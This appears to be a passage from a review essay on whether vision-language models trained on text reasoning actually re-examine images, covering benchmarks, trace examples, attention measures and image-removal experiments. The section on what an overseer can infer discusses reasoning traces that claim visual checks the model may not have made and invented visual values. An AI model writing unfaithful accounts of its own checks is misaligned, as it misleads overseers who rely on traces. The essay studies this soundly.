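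With the image, the model gained 3.9 points on the version with the most information in the text and no more than 1.4 on any other. The untrained model could already answer half of the questions in that version without the image. These results seem to justify the worry about text-solvable questions.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Ye and colleagues tested on problems similar to the training data, where the untrained models scored very low without the figure, while Zhang and colleagues used benchmarks where models can score much higher from text alone. The models also differed in size. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 3B model on blank images, its average score rose by 2.5 points with the test images and 1.6 without them, so its gain depended somewhat more on seeing the image.

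Neither study used long traces from a teacher, so both are closer to text-only reinforcement learning than to Virgo. A blank or grey canvas is still an image, so the connector could in principle learn from it. Only Ye and colleagues' run with no images is strictly text-only training.

They also used a stricter test that needs no filter. Each item has two pictures with the same question but different correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the pictures will give the same answer twice and score zero. In one task, the model has to read the value of a point marked by an arrow on a plot. Training without images raised accuracy on this task by 10.8 points, compared with 14.3 for training with real figures. This is better evidence than X-Reasoner's filtered scores that training without images can improve a model's use of visual information.

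The improvement didn't extend to finding the right point. When the question named a point but no arrow marked it, the model trained on grey canvases scored 2.8 points lower than before, and even the one trained on real figures barely improved. Ye and colleagues then created training problems that a model can't solve without searching the picture, such as giving the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point among several. After 30 steps of training with the pictures, a 7B model's accuracy on more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 74.0%. Training on the same questions with grey canvases brought essentially no gain. Both models had frozen encoders and connectors, so the one trained with pictures must have learned to make better use of the same visual tokens.

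### The same puzzle as text, image or both

Hiding the image can show that a model needs it, but not how well the model reasons from it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, tested that reasoning with CrossMath, a set of 250 number puzzles. Each puzzle is a crossword-style grid of equations with some numbers missing. The model receives it as a picture, a text table, or both, and human annotators checked that the versions contain the same information.

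Qwen3.5-Plus, a large model released in 2026, solved 92.8% of the puzzles when given the text, 12.4% when given the picture and 74.8% when given both. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap between text and picture, because one wrong number fails the whole puzzle. The model filled in 97% of the individual missing numbers correctly from the text and 36% from the picture.

Xu and colleagues conclude that current models reason mainly in text and make limited use of visual evidence. The result with both versions only partly supports this. Adding the picture lowered the model's score by 18 points compared with the text alone, so the picture did affect its answers, though not in a useful way.

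Xu and colleagues also argue that the models' main problem isn't perception. Their best evidence is that models made few errors when asked to copy the pictures into tables. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) used a similar control and found that models could extract a problem from an image and solve it as text, yet did worse when working directly from the image. Xu and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. Accuracy falls as a missing number takes more steps to work out. For Qwen3.5-27B, it falls from 42% for one step to 6% for four or more. But misreadings would produce the same pattern, because a number that depends on more cells is more likely to depend on one that the model misread. Removing the borders between cells also hurt accuracy more than changing the font or background, which suggests that locating the cells was part of the difficulty.

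Sun and colleagues would attribute such a gap to shorter reasoning on image input. That explanation fits less well here because Xu and colleagues saw small models fall into repetitive loops and run out of space before answering. Long reasoning may still help in general. *TokenSwap* (2026) found an average gap of about 10 points between text-only and mixed text-and-image inputs for reasoning models, while most other models had larger gaps, often above 15 points. The reasoning models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that slow thinking narrowed the gap.

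Fine-tuning on puzzle pictures with written solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's score on pictures from 3.2% to 50.4%. Its score on text also rose, from 44.0% to 76.4%, even though every training puzzle was a picture. Reasoning transferred from images to text, the reverse of the direction in Virgo, which fits the shared-weights explanation. Xu and colleagues didn't test a model before and after text-only training, which would show whether that training narrows the gap between picture and text scores or only improves the text score.

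### Why a model that reads the image once passes

Liu and colleagues conclude from their filtered scores that X-Reasoner has "authentic multimodal reasoning capabilities". The scores support this only in the weak sense that part of the gain seems to depend on having the image. They don't show when or how often the model uses the image.

Single reading amounts to two steps, where x is the image, q the question, D the written description and a the answer:

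D = read(x, q)

a = reason(D, q)

Hiding the image from the start also removes D, so the model fails on any question that needs the image. With the image restored, better reasoning over D raises the score. A model that reads the image only once would therefore produce the same results as X-Reasoner.

In the umbrella example, no model could find the sales figures without the chart, so the filter would keep the question. A model that reads 55 and 35 correctly and subtracts carefully earns the point, whether or not it goes back to the chart. If a model misreads the second bar, it loses the point, and the score doesn't show whether it tried to check its reading.

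Neither the paired pictures nor CrossMath can show whether a model looks at the image again while it answers. A model could answer both questions in a pair after one correct reading, and it could fail a CrossMath puzzle because of a poor first reading that it never corrects. Testing whether it looks again requires intervening partway through the answer, as Sammani and Deligiannis did when they deleted the visual tokens.

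A trace can describe an image in detail even if the model didn't use the image. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) examined a model trained by reinforcement learning and found that, when the image was missing or blank, the model often reached the correct answer by making up specific visual values. When a trace gives the height of a bar or the length of a line, the model may have read it from the image, inferred it from the question, or invented it.

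## What the written reflections say about the image

A trace can at least show what a model writes when it misreads an image. Du and colleagues print one such case in enough detail to follow, and it is the clearest example of a model checking its reasoning but not its reading of the image.

### Virgo and the unemployment graph

The image is a line graph of unemployment from June to October, with one line for each of four levels of education. The task is to find the month with the smallest gap in unemployment between high-school graduates and people without a diploma, which is September. Qwen2-VL-72B, the model that Du and colleagues turned into Virgo, gave that answer with no written reasoning, while Virgo reasoned at length and chose August.

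Virgo first described the graph and correctly identified the two lines it had to compare. It then estimated the numbers for each month, in thousands.

| Month | Graduates | No diploma | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | – | – | 4 |
| July | – | – | 3.5 |
| August | 8.5 | 11.5 | 3 |
| September | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| October | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Virgo misread the September figure for graduates. If the true number is above 8,000 and Virgo's other readings are right, September has the smallest gap. The misreading produced a tie, but the question has only one correct option.

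The tie suggested that at least one reading was wrong. Virgo went through the months again and wrote down the same numbers. It then wrote that the question might allow more than one answer, and twice wrote "looking back" before repeating that the two months were equal. Finally, it suggested that a question with a single answer might call for the earliest month and chose August, though nothing in the question supports that rule. The closing summary still says that the gap was smallest in both months.

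Du and colleagues conclude that models trained this way "may have limited capacity for reflecting on perception". They call the case representative of several failures they examined, but don't say how many. The repeated numbers are consistent with Virgo reading the graph only once but, as in the umbrella example, it could also have read the graph again and made the same mistake. The printed trace also has gaps, so readers have to take the researchers' word that Virgo never questioned its reading.

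Both models worked from practically the same visual tokens, so unless the untrained model made a lucky guess among five options, those tokens contained enough information to pick September. The untrained model may have compared the gaps between the lines without converting them into numbers. Virgo rounded its readings to the nearest 500 people, which may have erased the difference between August and September. In that case, the mistake was putting the graph into words, and more reasoning over those words couldn't fix it.

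### Two traces that reached the right answer

In the semicircle problem, which Du and colleagues present as a success, Virgo's check only confirmed an answer it had already reached. The untrained model's mistake was mostly algebraic. For the two larger semicircles, it found the points where the curve meets the *x*-axis and treated them as the centres of circles. Better algebra was enough to fix this without a better view of the graph.

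Virgo may have used the graph twice. Its opening description gives the formula for the smallest semicircle as √(1 − (x − 1)²), but a few lines later it starts from √(2x − x²) and derives the first form from it. The untrained model also used 2x − x², so the second form is probably the label printed on the graph. Virgo may have gone back to the visual tokens for the label, though its written reasoning doesn't mention doing so, or it may have expanded its own formula, since the two forms are equal.

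Liu and colleagues give a similar example from X-Reasoner. The task was to count the bars below 40 in a chart with two bars for each year from 2014 to 2019, one for banknotes and one for coins. The untrained model listed only the six banknote bars and answered zero. X-Reasoner considered both kinds and began to list the coin bars below 40, but mistakenly included the 2019 bar, at 42.1. It then wrote "Wait, 42.1 is above 40" and removed that bar, but it also dropped the 2018 bar, which belonged on the list. It finally recounted all the bars year by year and got the correct total of three.

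The correction was about comparing 42.1 with 40, and the reading of 42.1 never changed. The two models also agree on all six banknote values, several to one decimal place, which suggests the numbers are printed on the chart and easy to read. X-Reasoner did better because its first description was more complete and it checked its own list. Liu and colleagues say it "seamlessly integrates" visual information into its reasoning, but a model that read every bar once and then worked only from the list could have produced the same trace.

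### Where reflections occur in a trace

Researchers chose these three traces as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of reflection is. To measure this, Jin and colleagues collected traces on MathVista problems, cut each trace into ten segments with equal numbers of tokens, and had GPT-4.1 mark whether each segment contained visual reflection, verbal reflection, both or neither. In the reasoning models, verbal reflection became more common until about the middle of the trace and then declined, while visual reflection declined steadily from the start. Jin and colleagues call this pattern "Look Light, Think Heavy". They also found that the models' attention shifted from the visual tokens to their own reasoning as the traces went on.

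The falling curve fits single reading, but the label covers more than reflection. The instructions to GPT-4.1 also count passages "actively describing" visual elements, such as a remark that there seems to be a red circle next to a box. A model that described the picture at the beginning and then only calculated would produce a falling curve without ever reconsidering its description. Virgo's opening description of the unemployment graph would probably count. The result is good evidence that models write about the image mainly at the start, but weaker evidence about how often they reconsider it.

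Jin and colleagues also found more reflection of both kinds in reasoning models, such as QVQ, than in ordinary ones, such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Trace length may explain part of this difference. Each tenth of a trace is marked only for whether it contains a reflective phrase, and a longer trace has more room for one in each tenth. The trend within a trace isn't affected, because its segments are all the same length.

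The study can't isolate the effect of text-only training, because Jin and colleagues don't say that any of their eight reasoning models was trained that way. Four of them belong to the VL-Rethinker and MM-Eureka families. Liu and colleagues cite both as examples of multimodal approaches, which they say often rely heavily on specially collected image data. The developers of a fifth, Skywork-R1V2, describe their method as multimodal reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues don't describe the training data for the other three (QVQ, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking). If models trained on images also write less about the image as they go on, the decline isn't unique to text-only training.

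The shortage of visual checks matters because models make more mistakes on steps that need the image. Jin and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, write sub-questions for individual steps of mathematics and logic problems. Some sub-questions needed the image and others needed only text. Models scored about 20 points lower on those that needed the image. Accuracy on these was also more closely correlated with accuracy on the full problems, so it seems extra checking would help most on the visual steps.

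### More reflection when the image is covered

Jin and colleagues also covered the critical parts of the MathVista images with mosaics. Both kinds of reflection became noticeably more common, but the models still rarely declined to answer.

The increase shows that the written reflections depend at least partly on the image. If the models inserted them at a fixed rate out of habit, a mosaic would make no difference. But the increase could have occurred without the models looking at the image a second time. They could have described a blurred region or failed to find a number on a first reading, and the missing number could then have caused trouble in the later reasoning.

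The failure to decline is harder to interpret. The study's standard prompt for mathematics problems requires a final answer in a box and doesn't mention declining. If Jin and colleagues used the same prompt here, some models may have answered because the instructions told them to. Even so, the test distinguishes between expressing a doubt and acting on it, since a model can write that part of the image is unclear and then give an answer that depends on that part.

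### Stated visual reflection after text-only training

The Open Vision Reasoner study is more direct evidence about text-only training, because Wei and colleagues counted reflections throughout a cold start that contained no images. They had GPT-4o look for four visual behaviours in the traces and for the textual counterpart of each. Two of these pairs concern checking:

- In visual reflection, the model says that it is going back to the image after noticing a possible mistake. The textual counterpart is backtracking, in which it abandons a line of reasoning and tries another.
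- In visual verification, the model says that it is comparing an intermediate conclusion with the image before moving on. The textual counterpart is the ordinary checking of steps or partial results.

The model wrote many visual reflections from the beginning of the cold start, so training on text alone is enough to make a model write that it is looking at the image again.

This could come from the teacher's traces. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't accept images, yet Wei and colleagues found that it often wrote phrases such as "let me visualize" and "let me see the image" while solving text-only problems. Their example is a question about a circle and two parallel tangents from a 1969 American high-school exam. The student learned to reproduce these traces, including the phrases about looking at an image that didn't exist.

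Wei and colleagues compare these phrases to mental imagery in people. They believe the phrases became useful because the student model quickly connected them to real images. The counts don't test whether it made that connection, because GPT-4o judged only the written reasoning. The phrases may have appeared early simply because stock phrases are among the easiest things to learn from two million traces. Their idea is still plausible. The backbone had learned from earlier training to associate words such as "image" with visual tokens, so writing the phrase might lead the model to retrieve information from those tokens.

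During the subsequent reinforcement learning on a mixture of text and image problems, visual reflection first became rarer and then more common than ever. Wei and colleagues think the model memorised every available pattern during the cold start, and that reinforcement learning then kept the useful ones. The initial drop does suggest that many of the early phrases weren't helping. The later rise is harder to interpret, because responses also grew much longer, leaving more room for reflections of every kind.

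A ratio reduces this problem. Wei and colleagues define the transfer rate of a behaviour as

transfer rate = frequency of the visual behaviour / frequency of its textual counterpart

and measure both on a subset of MathVision. For visual reflection, the rate rose from 2.5% to 17.3% over the course of training. Backtracking itself also became more common, so visual reflection must have increased about sevenfold or more. At the end, the model still backtracked in its reasoning nearly six times for each time it said that it was returning to the image. The increase covers training with images as well as text, so text-only training can't take all the credit.

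Visual verification stayed close to zero throughout, even though the model checked its reasoning more and more often. This gap may be more serious than the decline that Jin and colleagues describe. Visual reflection starts when the model detects a problem, but many misreadings cause no obvious one. In the umbrella example, sales of 55 and 45 are plausible, so a model would catch the error only if it routinely compared its readings with the chart.

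Wei and colleagues suggest that visual verification didn't transfer because it has no direct precursor in text. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about seeing an image when it was stuck, but may rarely have written about comparing a result with an image. This would fit the view that the student mainly copied phrases, since it acquired only the visual habit already in its teacher's text. Wei and colleagues also offer another explanation, that going back after a mistake is more fundamental to visual reasoning, so reinforcement learning strengthened it first.

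These counts seem to conflict with the unemployment graph example, where Virgo didn't recheck its reading of the graph even after finding a contradiction. But Virgo was trained on 5,000 traces from earlier teacher models, and Du and colleagues didn't count its reflections. Virgo may have written fewer visual reflections, or may have written them in other traces.

### The same promise with different results

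Two traces from the finished Open Vision Reasoner show that the wording of a check reveals little. In the first, the model was given an image of a page from a technical report and asked whether the reinforcement learning phase or the reward model took longer to train. It first wrote that reinforcement learning took 24,000 GPU-hours and the reward model 60,000. It then wrote "Wait, let me check again" and copied out a passage with the figures reversed, which led to the correct answer.

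The passage the model copied very probably came from the visual tokens, because it includes wording about the training framework that appears neither in the question nor earlier in the response. The swap of two numbers is weaker evidence, since the model could have made it without looking at the page. This example is an exception to single reading, because a later reading corrected an earlier one. But the model had also trained on images, so the example doesn't show that text-only training is sufficient. A page of text is also easier to reread than a graph, because the model can copy the words directly.

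In the second trace, the model had to choose which of five graphs showed every possible pair of whole-number width and length for a rectangle with an area of 12. It worked out the six correct points by arithmetic and wrote that it would check the images, but then it mostly guessed. It wrote that the points in the second graph might be increasing, but that it was "Not sure". It then assumed that the first graph contained all six points and argued that, if so, that graph was correct. The answer was right, but the trace doesn't show whether the model found the points in the graph or only assumed they were there.

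### What an overseer can infer

Someone who reads traces to supervise a model may want to treat "let me check the image again" as a sign that the answer has had a second check. How much the phrase should count depends on how much more often the model writes it when it really does re-examine the image:

odds of re-examination after seeing the phrase = odds before × P(phrase | re-examined) / P(phrase | not re-examined)

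Nobody has measured these two probabilities for a model trained on text alone. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote similar phrases when there was no image to examine, and a student that imitates it learns to do the same. If the model writes the phrase about equally often in both cases, the fraction is close to 1 and the phrase is almost no evidence that the model used the image. The absence of such a phrase is also only weak evidence that the model didn't use the image, because a model can use the visual tokens without writing one.

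The sentences after the phrase are more useful to the overseer. If they only repeat earlier numbers, as Virgo's did, they don't show whether the model looked at the image. A correct detail that appears nowhere in the question or the earlier reasoning probably came from the image. The overseer has to check the detail against the image, since models can also invent convincing visual details.

In the tests with covered images, models reflected more when the information they needed was missing, and then usually answered anyway. An overseer therefore shouldn't take frequent checking as a sign of reliability. Many checks in one trace may mean that the model is having trouble with the image, which is a good reason to inspect the details it read from the image and used in its answer.

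It can also help to ask for a short answer without reasoning and compare it with the long one. The short answer won't always be better, but a disagreement can reveal a problem that the trace doesn't show. On the unemployment graph, the untrained model answered September in one line and Virgo answered August after a long trace, so an overseer with both answers would have had a reason to check the graph again.

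## Attention measurements and interventions during reasoning

Attention weights record where a model takes its information from. They are useful because a written trace can't establish whether the model uses the image while it reasons. *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that text-only cold starts raise attention to the image, while cold starts on visual traces leave it almost unchanged. This is the strongest evidence against the view that text-only training only teaches a model to reason for longer over its own words. It is weaker evidence that the model returns to the image while reasoning, because the paper measures attention only while the model processes the prompt.

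### The Visual Attention Score

The system prompt is the standing instruction at the beginning of the input, before the image and the question. The Visual Attention Score (VAS) compares attention to the image with attention to this prompt. Each layer of the backbone has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. For one head h in layer l, and one token i of the user's message, the score is

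VASᵢ(l, h) = (sum of Aᵢⱼ(l, h) over visual tokens j) / (sum of Aᵢⱼ(l, h) over system-prompt tokens j)

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j. The score for the whole model is the average of these ratios over all layers, heads and user tokens:

VAS = (1 / (L · H · |U|)) · Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ VASᵢ(l, h)

where L is the number of layers, H the number of heads in each and |U| the number of user tokens.

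In an invented example, a model has one layer with two heads, and the user's message has one word. The remaining attention goes to that word itself.

| | Attention to image | Attention to system prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Average of the ratios | | | 7.6 |

The image gets less total attention than the system prompt (0.40 versus 0.52), although the score of 7.6 seems to suggest that it gets far more. The score is an average over heads, and the first head dominates it because that head puts almost no attention on the system prompt.

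Suppose training halves the first head's attention to the system prompt, from 0.02 to 0.01, and leaves attention to the image unchanged. The first ratio becomes 30 and the score doubles to 15.1, even though attention to the image hasn't increased.

### Ten models and a correlation of 0.96

Luo and colleagues computed the score on 200 MathVista problems for ten models with about 7 billion parameters. Across the models, the score had a correlation of 0.96 with average performance on MathVista, MathVision, DynaMath and the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image.

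They classify R1-OneVision and ThinkLite-VL as examples of training on multimodal reasoning data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from X-Reasoner's, report in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* that ThinkLite-VL and MM-Eureka were trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no cold start.

| Model | Visual Attention Score | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.5 | None |
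| R1-OneVision | Below 10 | Visual cold start, then reinforcement learning |
| ThinkLite-VL | Below 10 | Reinforcement learning only |
| MM-Eureka | Below 10 | Reinforcement learning only |
| ReVisual-R1, after cold start | 10 to 15 | Text cold start |
| ReVisual-R1, final | 10 to 15 | Text cold start, then reinforcement learning |
| Open Vision Reasoner, after cold start | Above 15 | Text cold start |
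| Open Vision Reasoner, final | Above 15 | Text cold start, then reinforcement learning |
| MiMo-VL, two versions | Above 15 | Xiaomi's own model, with and without reinforcement learning |

The most useful measurements are those of the cold-start versions of ReVisual-R1 and Open Vision Reasoner. Both began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had trained only on text when Luo and colleagues measured them, so later image training can't explain their higher scores. The encoder and connector had received no training signal, so text-only training must have changed how the backbone distributes its attention when it reads a prompt with an image.

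The correlation is less informative than its size suggests. Six of the ten models come in pairs from three projects, so there are fewer than ten independent cases. The models at the top also had much more training on hard problems, which would raise their benchmark averages regardless of their attention. Luo and colleagues don't control for the amount of training or the length of the answers, and either might correlate with the benchmarks just as well.

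Their own final model is a partial counterexample. They trained it with objectives that directly reward attention to the image, and its attention score reached 18.9. It averages 54.2 on MathVista, MathVision and the image-only version of MathVerse. ReVisual-R1 has a lower attention score, between 10 and 15, but its developers report an average of 58.5 on the same three benchmarks. Different teams' results aren't fully comparable, but the gap suggests that raising the attention score doesn't by itself improve reasoning as much as the correlation would predict.

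### More attention to the image or less to the system prompt

Both changes seem to have contributed. Luo and colleagues also plotted the attention to each part of the prompt, and they describe the text-trained models as shifting attention from the system prompt to the image. They report 15–20% higher attention to visual features in these models than in R1-OneVision and ThinkLite-VL.

If the 20% increase in attention is relative, it accounts for only part of the difference in scores. Open Vision Reasoner's score is at least twice that of the untrained model, which R1-OneVision closely resembles. With 20% more attention in the numerator, the ratio doubles only if attention to the system prompt falls by about 40%. The calculation is rough because an average of ratios doesn't behave exactly like a single ratio, but it suggests that a large part of the rise comes from reduced attention to the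 system prompt.

Luo and colleagues don't say whether they gave all ten models the same system prompt. A longer or less familiar prompt could change the denominator even if the model treated the image the same way.

Text-only training may have this effect because long traces on hard problems reward attention to the details of the problem statement, while a stock instruction at the beginning rarely helps predict the next step. That habit could carry over to the visual tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest more broadly that reasoning patterns learned from text help the model stay grounded in the image, but they don't test how this happens.

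### A score that the trace can't change

The formula averages over the tokens of the user's message. The backbone uses causal attention, so these tokens can't attend to anything the model writes afterwards, and their attention weights are fixed before the answer begins. The score therefore doesn't depend on the length of the answer or on whether the model attends to the image again while writing it.

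Luo and colleagues nonetheless describe Open Vision Reasoner's stronger attention as lasting "throughout the entire inference process". Their main plot shows attention by layer, and the more detailed plots divide it among the image, the user's instructions and the system prompt, with no category for generated tokens. The appendix doesn't repeat the comparison for generated tokens either. If their calculations follow the printed formula, the result describes how the model first processes the image and the question.

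This still matters for understanding what text-only training does. A better first reading could help a model find the right bar or label, and it would raise benchmark scores by using the same visual tokens more fully. But a model could do this while reading the image only once.

Computing the same ratio over generated tokens would only partly solve the problem. Write s(t, j) for the match between the query at step t and the key at position j. All the attention weights at step t have the same denominator, which cancels out, so the ratio becomes

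(sum of exp(s(t, j)) over visual tokens j) / (sum of exp(s(t, j)) over system-prompt tokens j)

Suppose that early in a trace the image receives 30% of the attention and the system prompt 3%, and that by the end they receive 3% and 0.3%. The ratio of image attention to system prompt attention is 10 both times, so it can't measure the shift of attention from the image to the model's own reasoning, which is the change most other studies report.

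Luo and colleagues use this kind of ratio as a reward in the reinforcement learning stage of their method, but not to compare text-only and visual cold starts.

### Whether visual traces really fail to raise attention

Luo and colleagues call the lack of change after visual cold starts "Lazy Attention Localization". In the main comparison, the evidence comes only from R1-OneVision, since the other two models in its group had no cold start. According to their list of checkpoints, R1-OneVision had also gone through reinforcement learning before they measured it. They found the same lack of change in Vision-R1 on MathVision problems.

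Both models learned from traces based on written descriptions of the images, and R1-OneVision's data may also be low quality overall. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on that data, its average over seven benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 44.6. Results from two models trained on such traces don't establish that visual traces in general leave attention unchanged.

In the same study, fine-tuning on visual traces did raise the attention score in one case. Luo and colleagues created 30,600 visual traces with phrases such as "check the image again" inserted into the reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them. The score rose from 7.5 to 10.1 before they added any objective that targets attention, which is at the lower end of ReVisual-R1's range. They used about a ninth as many examples as ReVisual-R1's text cold start, but passed through the data 20 times.

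The amount of training may explain some of the remaining difference. Open Vision Reasoner has a higher score than ReVisual-R1 and learned from far more text. But the amount can't be the only factor, because Liu and colleagues list about 157,000 training examples for R1-OneVision, whose attention hardly changed. Problem difficulty and trace quality could both matter. Measuring attention after training on matched text and visual problems would help separate these factors.

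### Changing attention during inference

To test whether attention affects reasoning, Luo and colleagues changed it in finished models without any further training. In every layer and head, they strengthened the contribution of the image and weakened that of the system prompt:

Ẑ = Z + α_img · M_img ⊙ Z − α_sys · M_sys ⊙ Z

Z is the quantity that the intervention modifies inside the attention computation. The masks M_img and M_sys select the entries for the image and the system prompt, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The two constants α set the strength of each change.

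They tried this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and on the cold-start versions of ReVisual-R1 and Open Vision Reasoner, using MathVista, MathVision and the image-only version of MathVerse. Performance improved by 1–2% when α_sys was between 0 and 0.4. Since this range includes zero, strengthening attention to the image seems to help even without weakening attention to the system prompt.

The intervention is better evidence about cause than the correlation, because the weights, training data and questions were the same with and without the change. Luo and colleagues conclude that the distribution of attention is "a decisive factor" in reasoning ability, but the effect is too small to support that. A gain of one or two points on MathVista is 10 to 20 more correct answers out of 1,000, while ReVisual-R1's text cold start raised its average over six benchmarks by 12.7 points. The effect may be small because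 the modification was weak or crude, but in that case the experiment can't show how much of the effect of text-only training is due to changes in attention.

Luo and colleagues' experiment also can't separate a better first reading of the image from later re-examination. They don't limit the modification to the generated part of the sequence, so it could have helped while the model was reading the question. Applying it only after the first few hundred words of the answer would test whether late attention to the image is useful. The reverse experiment would be more informative about text-only training. Researchers could lower Open Vision Reasoner's attention to the image to the untrained model's level and measure how much of its improvement disappears.

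A model that attends more to the image may still attend to the wrong part of it. The Visual Attention Score adds up attention to all the visual tokens, so a model could raise it by attending to the blank background of a chart. In the umbrella example, only attention to the May bar and the axis would help the model correct its misreading.

### Falling attention in longer traces

Studies that track attention as a model generates its answer generally find that the image's share declines. Liu and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a similar model that doesn't reason at length. The reasoning model attended less to the image, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the instructions. Its attention to the image was also more scattered, while the other model gradually focused on the relevant parts.

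They then lengthened the reasoning artificially. First they collected long and short answers and averaged the model's internal states over each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction d in each layer, and they added a multiple of it while the model was answering:

steered state = state + α · d, with α between −0.15 and 0.15

Positive values of α made the reasoning longer, reduced attention to the image and increased attention to the instructions. In one example, the model had to say whether a picture contained a grey wall. It answered correctly at its normal reasoning length. Steering it towards longer reasoning moved its attention from the picture to the end of the question.

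Steering doesn't isolate the effect of length, because adding d changes the states from which the model computes its attention. It could therefore directly reduce attention to the image even if the length stayed the same. The traces were also short for slow thinking. The plotted results cover up to 600 tokens on reasoning tasks and 300 on perception tasks, whereas Open Vision Reasoner's answers averaged about 7,000 tokens when its reinforcement learning began.

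These results don't quite match those of Luo and colleagues, who found that R1-OneVision distributed its attention almost exactly like the model it came from. Both teams worked with descendants of Qwen2.5-VL. The difference could come from the models, the questions or the measure. If a model's attention to the image and to the system prompt falls by the same proportion, the image's share of attention falls but the Visual Attention Score stays the same.

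Jin and colleagues found that attention shifted from the visual tokens to the model's own reasoning in much longer traces from four models: Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking, and the 8B and 30B versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking. They present the shift as heat maps without summary statistics, so it's hard to say how fast it was or whether it differed between models. They don't describe any of the four as trained on text alone, and Qwen3-VL's cold start included visual problems, so the decline in visual attention isn't unique to text-only training. As recently as August 2026, *Remember-R1* described "visual forgetting" as a key weakness of current models in long reasoning.

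"Forgetting" may be too strong a word for a falling share of attention. Some decline would occur even if the model found each visual token just as relevant as before. Suppose that an input has 576 visual tokens and 100 other tokens, and that every position matches the current query equally well. After t generated words, the image's share is

576 / (676 + t)

which is 74% after 100 words and 7.5% after 7,000. The image has lost nine tenths of its share only because there is more text.

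A small overall share of attention also doesn't prevent the model from finding a particular detail. If one visual token in this example exceeds every other position by 9 in the exponent of the attention formula, its weight is e⁹, or about 8,100, times that of any other position. Even after 7,000 words, this token would get just over half of the attention. Re-examination depends on whether the model produces a query that matches the relevant visual token this strongly when it needs to check something, and an average over the whole trace could easily miss a few brief moments when it does.

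The two sets of findings don't contradict each other, because text-only training may increase attention to the image when the model reads the prompt, while the image's share of attention still falls as the trace gets longer. A text-trained model could start with more attention to the image than the untrained model and end with less, since its answers are so much longer. None of these studies tests this by tracking a text-only-trained model's attention through its trace.

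### Removing the image partway through

Deleting the image is a more direct test of whether the model still needs it. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on QVQ-72B-Preview, the slow-thinking model that supplied some of Virgo's comparison traces. A different team wrote *Reading, Not Thinking*.

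They first excluded the 30.9% of MathVista questions that the model could answer from the text alone. The test on the remaining questions had four steps:

1. Let the model answer normally, with the image.
2. Divide its trace into eight parts with equal numbers of tokens.
3. Keep the first k parts, clear the key-value cache, and give the model the question and those parts without the image.
4. Let the model finish the answer from there.

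Accuracy was 43.1% with the image present throughout and 40.9% when Sun and colleagues removed it halfway (k = 4). Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20%. The written trace therefore contained, by the midpoint, nearly everything the model would use from the image.

Clearing the cache makes this test stricter than that of Sammani and Deligiannis, who left the vectors of the question's words in place. QVQ had to process the question and the partial trace again as plain text, so it could use only the visual information it had already put into words.

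Sun and colleagues describe the loss from removing the image as proportional to e⁻ᵏ. This can't be exactly right, because a loss of 2.2 points at k = 4 would imply a loss of 120 points at k = 0. If the loss at k = 0 is about 20 points, the two values fit e^(−0.55k) instead. On that curve, removing the image a quarter of the way through would still lower accuracy by nearly 7 points. This would mean that QVQ still uses the image after a brief opening description. It might keep processing new parts of the image over the first quarter or so of the trace, or it might return to parts it has already processed. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these possibilities.

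The small loss at the midpoint could also have causes other than the model failing to look at the image again. Many traces may already contain the answer by then and spend the second half checking it, in which case removing the image would change nothing, even if the model normally used it for those checks. Removing the image may also have spoiled some correct answers while keeping the model from abandoning others, and these effects would partly cancel in the net loss of 2.2 points. Assuming the standard set of 1,000 MathVista questions, 691 remained after the filter and the loss amounts to about 15 answers, so it could be partly due to chance.

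Cases where the model misreads the image in the first half are more informative. If it recovers from some of these errors only when the image is present, it must be re-examining the image. Sun and colleagues don't report these cases separately.

They also measured QVQ's attention. An eighth of the way into the trace, it still attended strongly to the image, but this attention then declined unevenly across the layers. In several individual cases they examined at layer 16, little attention to the image remained after about the first fifth of the tokens. Together with the removal test, this is fairly good evidence that QVQ's later reasoning depends mostly on its own text.

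The removal test doesn't establish the same for a model trained only on text traces, because it covers only QVQ, which Sun and colleagues don't describe as trained that way. Virgo would be a natural comparison because it has the same base model, Qwen2-VL-72B. The cold-start versions of ReVisual-R1 and Open Vision Reasoner would be even more useful, since Luo and colleagues have already measured higher attention in both. If that attention leads the models to re-examine the image later, removing it halfway should hurt them more than it hurts a model with a lower attention score.

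### Putting the image back or replacing it

Sun and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, giving a model the image a second time. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on visual traces from QVQ. When the model was halfway through an answer, they added a compressed copy of the visual tokens after the reasoning so far, with a prompt to look at the image again. Without any special training for this, the average over MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse rose from 38.3 to 41.0. (They also developed a training method around the same idea.)

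The gain suggests that the first half of the trace had left out something useful. But the model also received an instruction to look again, and no control tested that instruction without the image. The instruction alone could have helped by prompting the model to reconsider its reasoning.

The backbone also processes the second copy of the visual tokens after the question and half of the reasoning, so it can use both to select the relevant details. The stored vectors of the original tokens don't depend on the question. Success with a second copy therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model could do as well by attending to the first.

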